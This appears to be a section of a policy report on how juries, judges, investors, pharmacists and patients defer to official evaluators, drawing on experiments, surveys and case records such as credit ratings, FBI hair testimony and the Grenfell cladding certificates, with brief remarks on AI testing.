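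The number of reasons for doubt made little difference. Of the readers given three reasons, 47% thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those given two. But the version with three reasons didn't differ significantly from the version with one, and readers' intention to take the drug was about the same across all versions.

The response to the unpublished studies is the most worrying, because a favourable result loses much of its value if someone can hide the unfavourable ones, as the earlier example of the developer with three evaluators showed. Of the readers who learned only about the unpublished studies, 12% still considered the benefit proven, compared with 10% of those whose text merely called for more research. Büchter and colleagues suggest that the public doesn't separate the size of an effect from the quality of the evidence for it. They also suggest that doubts may matter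 more to people who are comparing two treatments, since a patient offered only one drug can't do much with the news that its trials were small. This would help explain why Schwartz and Woloshin saw larger changes.

### Whether candour costs credibility

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or were told in words that the figure was uncertain.

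People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A reader who learns only that a figure is uncertain has to guess how large the error is, like the jurors who heard only that fingerprint examiners sometimes make mistakes.

The health trials mostly found that disclosing uncertainty caused no meaningful loss of trust. Büchter and colleagues found no meaningful drop in readers' ratings of the text, including its credibility, though readers who ignore a caveat have no reason to lower their ratings because of it. The main exception was in Norway, where participants found the summary less trustworthy when it combined explicit uncertainty language with a margin of error. The American trial showed no such loss.

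Disclosure should also cause some loss of trust. Holst and colleagues describe an earlier pair of trials in which people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence tended to assume it was high. Telling people it was low reduced their trust and their willingness to adopt the measure. If the evidence really was poor, they had trusted it too much before. A regulator has reason to worry only if admitting doubts about one product makes people distrust the regulator's sound findings on others. These experiments can't rule that out, because people in them mostly read one message from one source.

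### How disclosing a conflict can backfire

Disclosing an evaluator's interests has had more troubling results. The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Some participants, the estimators, looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and guessed what each was worth, earning more for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value for each.

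One group of advisers earned more when their estimator guessed accurately. The other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed high. Estimators in one of these groups didn't know about this incentive, while those in the other learned about it before using the advice.

Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more than uninformed estimators did, but by less than the extra $4 or so needed to cancel the added exaggeration. They earned less than the uninformed estimators, while their advisers earned more.

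Cain and colleagues explored the reasons in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Disclosure can also act as a moral licence, because advisers feel freer to mislead once the listener has had a warning. Listeners know which way the advice is biased but not by how much, and they find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Estimators came closer to discounting biased advice enough when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Similarly, the second fingerprint expert changed jurors' minds far more than a general warning did.

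*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest could lower people's trust in the advice and still increase the pressure on them to follow it. For example, a doctor might recommend a clinical trial and disclose that she receives a fee for each patient who joins. A patient may then trust the recommendation less but feel pressure to accept it, because refusing to her face would imply that she is corrupt or deny her the fee. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

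Later experiments suggest that these effects depend heavily on the setting. Ismayilova and Potters stated their result in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In a field experiment with about 1,900 people, Rose, Sah and colleagues sent patients with upcoming appointments letters about doctors' industry payments (*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, 2021). The letters taught patients about the payments but did not change their trust in the doctor or whether they kept the appointment. This suggests that disclosure need not backfire, but also that it may do little to protect patients.

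The coin experiment also lacked some of the restraints on real evaluators, because its advisers had no reputation to protect and couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. When Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), the prospect of disclosure led many to avoid the conflict. Sah found in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) that disclosure can also make advice less biased in professions with a strong norm of putting clients first. A disclosure rule may therefore work better on evaluators who can turn down a client's money, including some who test AI systems, than on those whose whole business depends on it.

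Disclosing limits should carry less of this risk. The coin estimators couldn't calculate a correction from knowing that their advisers wanted a high guess, but a reader who learns that a test misses 40% of dangerous products can. The social pressure that Sah and colleagues found should also be weaker, because a patient who rejects a drug after reading its label doesn't insult anyone. Moral licence is harder to rule out, because an evaluator who has admitted that one part of a test was weak may feel less obliged to improve it. The drug and wording trials couldn't detect this effect because they didn't give evaluators a chance to react.

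### Critical audit matters

Company auditors check a company's accounts and issue an opinion on them. For decades, almost every company that passed received nearly the same text. Since 2019, the US audit regulator has required the auditors of large companies to add "critical audit matters" to that text. These are matters that the auditor raised, or had to raise, with the board's audit committee, that relate to material accounts or disclosures, and that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. A typical example is the value of an asset that nobody trades. The auditor must explain why each matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it, but the company still passes.

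Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) tested an early version of this idea in *Do Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs in the Audit Report Change Nonprofessional Investors' Decision to Invest?* with business school graduates who invested for themselves. Those who read a critical audit matter paragraph about uncertain valuations were more likely to decide against investing in the company than those who read a standard audit report or those who read similar information in a footnote from the company's managers. The comparison with the footnote suggests a status effect that worked against the company, with the warning carrying more weight because it came from the independent auditor. The warning had less effect when the auditor added a paragraph on how the audit had resolved the problem.

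Investors aren't always right to avoid a company because its auditor flagged a matter. Auditors flag matters that were hard to judge, which doesn't mean the company judged them badly. In the first year of the rule, nearly every large company's report contained at least one flagged matter, so the presence of one could hardly separate good accounts from bad ones. Investors would have to read what the matter is about. An experiment could test whether they do by varying how well the auditor handled the flagged matter and checking whether investors preferred the companies with better audits.

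When investors sue an auditor over accounts that turned out to be wrong, jurors may have to decide whether the auditor is liable. In *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (2016), Brasel, Doxey and colleagues found that mock jurors sometimes held auditors less liable if the auditors had flagged the misstated area in advance, but only when the misstatement would otherwise have been hard to foresee. The jurors reasoned that the warning let investors see the problem coming. Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020) found a similar "forewarning effect" among groups that included financial analysts and lawyers.

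Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) found the reverse in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability*. When the accounting rules were precise, disclosing critical audit matters made jurors more likely to hold the auditor liable. A juror can take the same warning as evidence that investors knew about the risk, or that the auditor knew about it and still missed the error. Jurors may favour the second reading when the rules are precise, because the auditor then has less excuse for the error.

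Auditors who expect a warning to protect them have a reason to flag every difficult estimate, and perhaps to argue less with the client about each one. *Does Considering Key Audit Matters Affect Auditor Judgment Performance?* (Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis, 2019) reports signs of this from an experiment. Auditors who had considered key audit matters, the international equivalent of the American rule, were more willing to accept the accounting treatment the client wanted.

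## Surveys and interviews with judges, professionals and the public

Surveys and interviews can cover real trials and real drugs, which experiments mostly can't. But they depend on what people remember and are willing to say, and researchers don't control which evaluator a judge or patient hears from. Cecil and Willging's study of experts appointed by US federal judges is still the most useful of this kind, because it asked judges what had happened in particular cases.

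Cecil and Willging sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Of these, 86 had appointed an expert, just over half of them only once. They then interviewed 68 of the 86 by telephone.

### How often the outcome matched the expert's advice

Of 58 judges, 51 reported an outcome consistent with the expert's advice, and only two reported an inconsistent one. In two other cases, the expert had explained the technical issues without giving advice, and in the last three, the judge had combined the expert's information with other information.

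Neither of the two exceptions was really a disagreement about the science. In one, the judge ruled that the plaintiff had not met the legal burden of proof. In the other, the judge chose a remedy on legal grounds but found the expert's analysis useful.

An outcome consistent with the appointed expert's opinion doesn't prove that the judge depended on it, though. Of the 51 judges who reported such an outcome, 21 added that the opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. Cecil and Willging hadn't asked about this, so other judges may have thought the same without mentioning it. In three of the 21 cases, the judge had doubts about one party's expert until the appointed expert confirmed that expert's testimony.

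Some judges also described weighing the appointed expert's work piece by piece. One said the appointed expert's testimony dominated in some areas, while the parties' experts knew more in others. Another gave the appointed expert more credence "because he was neutral", which is a status effect.

Cecil and Willging interviewed judges but not jurors, which made juries harder to study. Judges described twelve jury cases, and in most of them the appointed expert seemed to dominate. Two judges were unsure how much the expert had influenced the jury, and a third recalled an award that split the difference between the court's expert and a party's. In one of the twelve cases, the jurors heard from no expert except the court's.

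The best numbers come from asbestos trials before Judge Carl Rubin, who routinely appointed a medical expert when the two sides' doctors contradicted each other about whether a plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease. Rubin called the expert to testify and asked what the expert had done to prepare, whether the expert had an opinion about the disease, and what that opinion was. The side that the opinion hurt most could then cross-examine the expert. Rubin later reported that juries had agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases.

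This much agreement is unlikely to arise by chance, but measuring the expert's influence requires knowing how often the same juries would have reached the same verdict without hearing the expert. If they would have done so in 13 of the 16 cases, the expert had no effect on the total, but if they would have done so in eight, the effect was large. The first possibility isn't far-fetched, because in the malpractice studies that Hans and Saks reviewed, verdicts generally agreed with the opinions of neutral physicians whom the jury never heard.

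The three disagreements might be more informative than the 13 agreements, but the published count doesn't show whether the expert's examination was weaker in those three cases. If it was, the juries were responding to its quality. If it was just as thorough, they may have been swayed by sympathy or a good lawyer.

### Why agreement was likely anyway

Cecil and Willging qualified their own result, noting that experimenters, including Brekke and colleagues, had not shown that jurors defer more to appointed experts. They also pointed out that judges appoint experts mainly when the ordinary process has broken down. In 18 of 36 cases from judges who had made only one appointment, one or both sides had failed to present credible expert testimony. In many of those 18, the judge had no credible evidence on the technical issue. Other judges appointed an expert because the parties' experts contradicted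 each other and nothing else could settle the matter.

As in Cooper and Hall's mock trial, an expert who breaks a tie should usually prevail. A judge who finds the other evidence evenly balanced should side with the expert whether the expert is right 60% or 95% of the time, so the rate of agreement doesn't measure how much the judge trusts the expert.

A judge's agreement with an appointed expert can indicate over-reliance when the other evidence already favours one side. Suppose that evidence makes it 80% likely that the plaintiff is right, but the expert sides with the defendant. The expert is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the other evidence. The expert's opinion reduces the odds in the plaintiff's favour from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (4 divided by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3), which is a 63% chance. The judge should still find for the plaintiff, and a judge who regularly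 sided with the expert in such cases would be over-relying. However, judges rarely appoint an expert when the other evidence already favours one side.

A later survey of state judges fits this explanation. *Utilization of Rules 614 and 706 in Fact-Finding* (Jurs, 2013) reports replies from 118 trial judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota, only 26 of whom had ever appointed an expert. Of those 26, 12% had done so to clarify a single point in earlier testimony, while 35% had wanted help with several points that no earlier testimony had covered. An appointed expert's opinion will usually decide a point that earlier testimony did not cover.

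Judges' general attitudes are harder to measure because their answers depend on the question. In Cecil and Willging's survey, 87% of the federal judges who answered said that appointed experts were likely to be helpful in at least some types of case. A decade later, Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002) asked federal judges when they would use each of 17 ways to manage expert evidence (*Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*). According to Jurs, 74% ruled out appointing an expert. Judges may have changed their minds, or they may approve of appointing experts in principle but not expect to do it themselves.

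Private contact between judges and experts is another reason to expect rulings to agree with the expert. More than half of the judges who answered a question about such contact in Cecil and Willging's interviews had talked to the expert without the parties present. About half of those judges discussed only procedural matters, such as the expert's availability, but others wanted the expert to teach them technical material. One expert sat with the judge throughout a long trial and discussed the evidence during breaks. Another checked the judge's draft opinion for technical errors.

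High agreement between judges and court-appointed experts is also to be expected in courts that appoint experts routinely. In German civil cases, the court normally chooses the expert, and the country's highest civil court expects judges to think through the technical reasoning themselves rather than rely on the expert's authority. German judges nevertheless seem to adopt the expert's technical assessment almost every time. They don't reserve appointments for deadlocks, but they do appoint experts when they lack the knowledge to decide for themselves. A judge can therefore sincerely report having examined an opinion critically and still have had no way to find its mistakes.

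In 1993 Cecil and Willging wrote that appointed experts strongly influence outcomes, and that whether the influence is appropriate "is a different question". In a letter from the Federal Judicial Center (1997) to a law professor drafting changes to Rule 706, they went further and listed among the problems that judges and juries may defer to appointed experts more than they should. The letter draws on the same interviews, which didn't measure the experts' accuracy, so this is best read as an informed worry. It also mentions that only two of 65 judges had any reservations about their expert's service, though a judge who couldn't assess the science before the trial would seldom find out afterwards that the expert had been wrong.

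### Whether to tell the jury

If the problem is the official title, a court could choose not to tell the jury that it appointed the expert. American lawyers have argued about this for decades. Cecil and Willging treat the phrase "aura of infallibility" as a warning from the committee that drafted the rules, but the committee was only reporting a claim, for which it cited a 1961 law review article by Levy. The committee also wrote, in notes reprinted in the United States Code's *Rule 706* (2012), that the provision on telling the jury about the appointment "seems to be essential" if appointed experts are to be fully effective.

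Opponents included the Association of Trial Lawyers of America, which feared that jurors who knew the court had appointed an expert would let that expert decide the case. One federal court thought an appointed expert could turn a trial by jury into a "trial by witness".

In practice, juries usually learned that the court had appointed the expert. Cecil and Willging's interviews about individual appointments covered seven jury trials in which the expert testified, and in six of them the judge or a lawyer disclosed the appointment. In one, the side that the expert favoured had the court's order read aloud, then questioned the expert about neutrality and payment. In the seventh trial, neither side seems to have gained enough from the expert's report to want to tell the jury about the appointment.

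The judges who favoured secrecy were mostly describing what they would do. Two who had appointed several experts said they would forbid lawyers to mention the appointment. One of them would let the side favoured by the testimony call the expert as if the expert were its own witness. That removes the official title, but jurors may then wrongly assume that this side hired the expert, and discount the testimony for a bias that doesn't exist. A third judge would have disclosed the appointment of a technical expert in a patent case but not that of an orthopaedic expert in an injury case. Another saw disclosure as useful because parties were more willing to settle when they knew the jury would hear about the appointment.

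As a compromise, two judges disclosed the appointment but told jurors not to give the expert more weight because of it. One of them was still unhappy with the procedure and thought the judge's choice of expert shouldn't influence the jury at all.

A deeper problem is that jurors who obey the instruction would ignore any extra weight that a neutral opinion deserves. It might be better to tell them how the court found the expert and who is paying. Judges told Cecil and Willging that they found experts fairly easily, largely through personal and professional contacts. A juror who knew that would have good reason to believe the expert was independent of the parties, but much less reason to believe the expert was the best in the field.

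In 1993 Cecil and Willging wrote that controls such as gagging the lawyers and disguising who had called the witness were untested. Brekke's experiment comes closest to testing disguise, and its results suggest that hiding the appointment might keep jurors more attentive to the content of the testimony. Later experiments tested other things. Robertson and Yokum gave some of their mock jurors an instruction explaining what a blind expert was, which is closer to an endorsement than a caution. The judicial warning in the hair comparison study described earlier failed, but it concerned the limits of a method, not the status of a witness.

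Testing the compromise properly would take three versions of the same trial, with the expert's appointment hidden, disclosed, or disclosed with a caution. The researchers would also need to vary the quality of the expert's work. Otherwise, a caution that made jurors ignore a careful expert would look like a success.

Lawyers can cross-examine an appointed expert whatever the jury knows, but the questioning seems to have been gentle. Of 20 judges whose experts had testified at a trial or hearing, 15 said explicitly that a lawyer had cross-examined the expert, and none suggested that the expert had been ruffled. The 1997 letter suggests that the rule might address limits on such questioning, because experts who had served worried about facing hostile lawyers from both sides with no lawyer of their own to object. Limits might persuade more good scientists to serve, but they would also make it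 harder for jurors to discover when an appointed expert had done poor work.

### What pharmacists and patients think approval means

Researchers can check survey respondents' beliefs about drug approval against the public rules for approving a drug. The interviews with judges are harder to assess because nobody knows how often the appointed experts were right.

In *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022) asked American pharmacists in clinical practice the same questions as the earlier survey of physicians about "breakthrough" drugs, and analysed 226 responses. The table compares the two professions.

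| | Physicians | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Got at least two of three questions on FDA approval right | 27% | 58% |
| Got at least two of three questions on the breakthrough designation right | 46% | 78% |
| Chose the "breakthrough" drug over one described by the definition | 94% | 88.5% |

The pharmacists knew much more about the rules but liked the label almost as much. Two-thirds correctly said that the designation requires only preliminary evidence. Yet 63% were fairly or very certain that a breakthrough drug is a major advance over existing treatments, although preliminary evidence better supports hope than certainty. If this pattern is real, teaching professionals what an official label means may do little to change how they respond to it.

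However, the results include only 9.6% of the pharmacists Herink and colleagues contacted, and those who cared about drug regulation were probably more likely to reply. The two surveys also took place years apart. The choice between drugs has the weakness noted earlier, that only one of the descriptions mentions a gap in the evidence.

One knowledge question asked pharmacists whether approval requires a statistically significant result, a clinically significant one, both or neither. The approval standard is published, but it is still hard to settle on the correct answer. Herink and colleagues accepted only "neither", so they marked 83% of pharmacists wrong. Wang and colleagues, in their account of the approval system, say that a company must show a statistically significant effect, which would make the 24% who chose statistical significance alone right. The finding that 59% thought approval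 requires a clinically significant result is safer, because that belief is wrong on either account. It would lead a pharmacist to expect too much of a newly approved drug.

Patients' beliefs vary more widely. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, a researcher interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer in early 2025. The interviews averaged nearly an hour. Almost all of the women knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has more than one way of doing so. Many thought, roughly correctly, that approval means a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Others assumed that an approved drug helps most people or is better than the standard treatment. Some participants in the 2011 drug trial had similarly inflated expectations.

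Over two decades, the FDA approved 24 drugs for 42 uses in breast cancer. For 41% of those uses, there is evidence that the drug lengthens life, typically by a little under three months, and for 14% there is evidence that it improves quality of life.

Some of the women were already sceptical. One expected never to be cured, whatever the FDA approved, and others suspected that drug companies had too much influence over the agency. Several compared taking an approved drug of uncertain benefit to joining a clinical trial, although the interviewer hadn't asked about trials. They wanted clearer information about whom a drug had helped, whom it hadn't, and why the FDA had approved it.

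Long interviews with thirty volunteers from support organisations can't show how common these beliefs are, but they are better for finding beliefs that a questionnaire would miss. The women coped with uncertainty largely by trusting their doctors, and one said that if her doctor was confident, she would be too. A patient like her may have no opinion about the FDA's standards and still rely on them heavily, because her doctor does. Disclosure that corrected her beliefs about approval but not her doctor's would then achieve little.

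### Expecting more than the evaluator offers

Accountants call a similar misunderstanding the "audit expectation gap", the difference between what auditors do and what the public thinks they do. An auditor offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, and usually checks only a sample of transactions. An investor who takes a clean audit opinion as proof that nobody has committed fraud, or that the company is a good investment, expects more from it than the auditor promised.

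Surveys can detect this kind of over-reliance fairly well, because auditing standards set out what an audit covers. Surveys are much worse at detecting excessive trust in the work auditors do perform, because that requires knowing how often audited accounts turn out to be wrong. A gap between what the public expects and what auditors do also doesn't always mean that the public expects too much. Some auditors do less than the standards require, and some standards may require less than investors could reasonably ask for. In those cases, explaining the limits of an audit would lower investors' expectations without improving the audit.

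People can also hold a mistaken belief without acting on it. An investor may think that auditors search for every fraud but ignore audit reports when buying shares. Conversely, an official may know that a test is weak but follow it to avoid blame. A survey of beliefs would not identify her as someone who defers too much, because she would answer every question about the test's accuracy correctly.

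Public opinion about AI testing is an even poorer measure of over-reliance. The 2026 Carnegie survey of Californians measured demand for AI testing, not belief in its accuracy. Some people may support a testing law because they distrust AI companies, and may still distrust them after their systems pass. Others may support it because they assume that a system that passes is safe, and only this second group is at risk of over-relying on the results. A survey could distinguish the two groups by asking what a pass would rule out, then comparing the answers with what the evaluator had tested.

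## Case records: credit ratings, forensic science, building certificates and risk scores

Records of real failures contain facts that surveys and mock trials can't provide, such as what an evaluator left out of its report and what happened to the people who relied on it. Inquiries, court opinions and market data document four cases especially well: credit ratings, the FBI's comparison of hairs, fire certificates for building products, and risk scores at sentencing. Governments or courts tried to fix the problems in all four, but in most cases they didn't check whether the fix had worked.

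### Credit ratings

In 1975 the SEC changed its capital rules to let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. It had to decide whose ratings counted, so it created the category of "nationally recognized" agencies. SEC staff admitted agencies by letter until Congress set up the present registration system in 2006. The Mercatus Center's *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization Standard* describes how other regulators wrote the recognised agencies' ratings into their own rules and lenders wrote them into private loan agreements.

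Investors might therefore follow a rating because a rule or contract required it, or because they believed the rating. The purchases look the same either way, but Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found an event that helps distinguish the two reasons.

In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). Investors could already see DBRS's ratings of some American companies, so recognition gave them no new information about those companies, but from then on a DBRS rating counted under the rules. Kisgen and Strahan compared each company's DBRS rating with its ratings from the other recognised agencies, then looked at how the yield on its bonds changed. The yield is the return investors demand for holding a bond, so a lower yield means cheaper borrowing.

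Yields moved in the direction of the DBRS rating, which is a status effect in the strict sense. A rating one notch higher (one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+) went with a fall of 39 basis points, or 0.39 percentage points, in a company's cost of borrowing. That saves $1.95 million a year on debts of $500 million.

If investors had taken recognition as a sign that DBRS was good at its job, its low ratings should have raised yields about as much as its high ratings lowered them, and the effect should have appeared at every grade. If investors were responding to legal rules instead, the effect should have appeared only where a DBRS rating changed what they were allowed to buy. Suppose a fund may hold only bonds that at least two recognised agencies rate as "investment grade", the upper part of the scale. DBRS and one other agency rate a bond just above the line, and a third agency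 rates it just below. The fund could buy the bond only after DBRS was recognised in February 2003. If the other two agencies had both rated the bond above the line and only DBRS had rated it below, the recognition of DBRS would have made no difference to the fund.

Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect came from cases in which DBRS gave the better rating, and that it was larger near the investment-grade line. Rules that constrained investors explain this pattern better than investors' belief in the ratings does, because an investor could pay more for a bond when a rule began to count its DBRS rating without misjudging the bond.

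That finding concerns company bonds and one newcomer. It can't show how much investors trusted Moody's and S&P, which had been rating bonds for most of a century, or whether they put too much trust in the two agencies' ratings of mortgage securities, which pay investors from thousands of pooled home loans.

The agencies' ratings of mortgage securities failed in 2007 and 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The Commission blamed both investors' trust in the ratings, on which they had relied "often blindly", and the rules that had obliged some investors to rely on them.

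The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed American mortgage securities without government backing to the end of 2013, and found that those first rated triple-A had lost 2.3% on average. That is a lot for a rating that is supposed to mean almost no risk, but far less than the downgrades suggest, because a downgrade doesn't always lead to a loss. Their figure excludes the securities that banks built by repackaging other mortgage securities, many of which did much worse. So how much investors lost by trusting the rating depended heavily on which triple-A securities they held.

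In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress addressed compulsory reliance on credit ratings by ordering federal agencies to remove them from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. A bank, for example, must now judge for itself whether a borrower has adequate capacity to repay. The order didn't apply to private contracts or to the state officials who regulate insurers.

*Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013) analysed a separate reform by state insurance regulators, who replaced ratings with outside firms' estimates of expected losses when calculating how much capital an insurer needed against its mortgage securities. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that after this reform, insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. This suggests that insurers had been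 selling more because of the old rule than because of the bad news in the rating. But the reform also cut the capital that insurers had to hold, and they became bigger buyers of risky new mortgage securities, so it isn't clear that their behaviour improved.

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue the agencies and required them to disclose more about their methods and past performance. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found no improvement in corporate bond ratings afterwards. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors than before. An agency can protect itself from blame by lowering everyone's ratings, but this doesn't help investors distinguish weak companies from sound ones.

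### The FBI's hair comparisons

The FBI Laboratory became an official evaluator without needing a licence. It belonged to the federal government, its hair examiners testified in 41 states, and judges admitted their testimony. Examiners compared the visible features of a hair from the crime scene and one from the suspect, side by side under a microscope. The laboratory also taught this method to several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses.

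Officials had reason to worry about the laboratory's testimony long before they reviewed the hair cases. In 1996 the Department of Justice (DOJ) set up a task force to find prosecutions that had involved unsound analysis or overstated testimony by FBI examiners, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2014) later examined how the task force had handled the cases of 13 of those examiners. The much larger hair review began only after courts had exonerated three men, each convicted partly on the testimony of a different FBI hair examiner.

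The review covered cases from before 2000, when the FBI began routinely testing the DNA in hairs. Government staff identified nearly 3,000 cases and had reviewed about 500 by March 2015. The counts below come from *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement by the FBI, the DOJ and two defence organisations, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

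| | Reviewed | With erroneous statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which hair testimony incriminated the defendant | 268 | 257 (96%) |
| Those trials that ended in a death sentence | 35 | 33 (94%) |
| Examiners (testimony or laboratory reports) | 28 | 26 (93%) |

By then, nine of the defendants sentenced to death had been executed and five had died of other causes. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2018 update found errors in 93% of 484 cases.

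An "error" here means a statement that "exceeded the limits of the science" (the review, quoted in Wisconsin Watch, 2017). The reviewers looked for three kinds of error, in which an examiner stated or implied that a hair came from one person and nobody else, attached a probability to the match, or cited long experience as proof of accuracy. Hairs aren't distinctive enough under a microscope to identify one person. The probabilities were baseless because researchers had never established how often hairs from different people look alike, as the ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000* explains. That frequency is the denominator of the likelihood ratio described earlier, so nobody can calculate the ratio without it.

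The 96% measures how examiners described their matches, not how often the matches were wrong. A 2002 study by two FBI scientists, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, is a better guide to accuracy. It compared microscope results with DNA tests of the same hairs. Examiners had associated 80 hairs with a particular person, and the DNA ruled that person out for nine of them, or 11%. Even this result makes the microscope look somewhat more accurate than it is, because police usually have other reasons to suspect the person whose hair they submit. Some of the 71 remaining associations would therefore have been correct whatever the examiner saw.

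A juror who believed an examiner's claim that a hair could only be the defendant's was over-relying on it and had no way to know that. There is no record of how many jurors believed such claims. Cole and colleagues count at least 129 people whom courts falsely convicted at least partly because of hair comparison, 15 of whom were sentenced to death. Many of these trials also had other bad evidence.

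The government's first remedies were for people already convicted. The FBI offered free DNA testing if a court ordered it or prosecutors asked for it, and in federal cases the DOJ waived procedural objections, such as missed deadlines, to requests for a new trial. But examiners had given most of the testimony in state courts, where each state could decide whether to do the same.

Since 2018 the DOJ has issued standard language limiting what its own examiners may say in many forensic fields. They typically may not claim that a match excludes everyone else in the world, claim that their method never errs, or cite the number of examinations in their career as a measure of accuracy. The hair review had found similar mistakes. These limits don't bind state and local laboratories.

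Better wording may not have saved many defendants. Cole and colleagues sorted testimony from false convictions by the FBI's own criteria and concluded that the "appropriate" testimony was just as damaging as the "erroneous" testimony. An examiner who says only that a hair is "consistent with" the defendant's stays within the limits of the science, but jurors may still take it to mean a match. In the firearms experiment described earlier, most cautious phrases also made no difference to verdicts. But Cole and colleagues studied only false convictions, so their sample can't show how many innocent defendants went free because an examiner had spoken carefully.

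In December 2023 an amendment to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, gave judges a firmer duty to screen such testimony. The side calling an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts and comes from reliable methods, and that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. Judges were already supposed to apply this standard, but many had admitted doubtful opinions and let the jury decide how much weight to give them. In notes to the amendment, its drafters also advise forensic experts who use subjective methods not to claim absolute certainty, and ask judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

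The amendment works differently from the standard language, because a jury never hears testimony that a judge excludes. If jurors assume that a judge has vetted the testimony they hear, as Schweitzer and Saks suggested, stricter vetting would make that assumption more accurate without anyone having to correct it. But the rule applies only in federal courts, unless a state adopts a similar one, and judges may find overstated opinions as hard to recognise as jurors do. A fair test would compare forensic opinions judges admitted before and after the change, and check each against what studies of the method support.

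### Certificates for the cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels that contractors had fitted in a recent refurbishment. Each panel had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. A public inquiry chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024.

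The panels had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA). The government had founded the BBA's forerunner in the 1960s to assess new building products, but by the time of the refurbishment the BBA earned its income from the manufacturers whose products it certified. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service vouched for the BBA's competence. Architects, contractors and building inspectors commonly accepted a BBA certificate as evidence that a product met the building regulations.

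The certificate, first issued in 2008, stated that the panels could be regarded as having a "Class 0" surface, a British grade for how a surface behaves in a fire. Builders could fix the panels flat with rivets or fold them into trays called cassettes. Most of the panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. In tests around 2005, cassettes had performed far worse than riveted panels, but the manufacturer, Arconic, didn't give the BBA those results. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from the market.

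Class 0 was also a poor guide to the danger even when a product truly met the standard, because it describes a panel's surface and not its core. In 2001, researchers working for the government ran a large-scale test on a wall with similar polyethylene-cored panels that had met Class 0, and it burned violently. Officials kept the results confidential and left the standard in the guidance. A reader who fully understood the BBA's certificate, and trusted it only as much as a Class 0 grade deserved, could therefore still have put dangerous panels on a tower.

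Celotex, which made the insulation behind the panels, had it tested as part of a complete wall at the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory. The first wall failed. The second passed with fire-resistant boards added near the temperature sensors, and the laboratory's report didn't mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that staff at the laboratory had been complicit in the deception. Local Authority Building Control, a membership body for councils' building inspectors, then issued its own certificate for the insulation without testing it again, which is the problem of copied endorsements that Goldman described.

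The inquiry blamed both the evaluators and the companies that deceived them. It found that the BBA had an "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers" and had failed to manage the conflict between attracting them and examining their products rigorously. It also found that the accreditation service had been too ready to trust the bodies it assessed to be candid. The economists' models of certifiers who depend on their clients' fees predict this kind of weakness even without the incompetence that the inquiry also found.

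It also blamed the certificates' readers. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor had not understood the fire safety rules well enough, and everyone involved in choosing the materials thought somebody else was responsible for their safety. A certificate can then be useful even to someone with no opinion on whether it is right, because it lets the work proceed. The polyethylene core was not hidden, and a competent designer could have asked what it would do in a fire.

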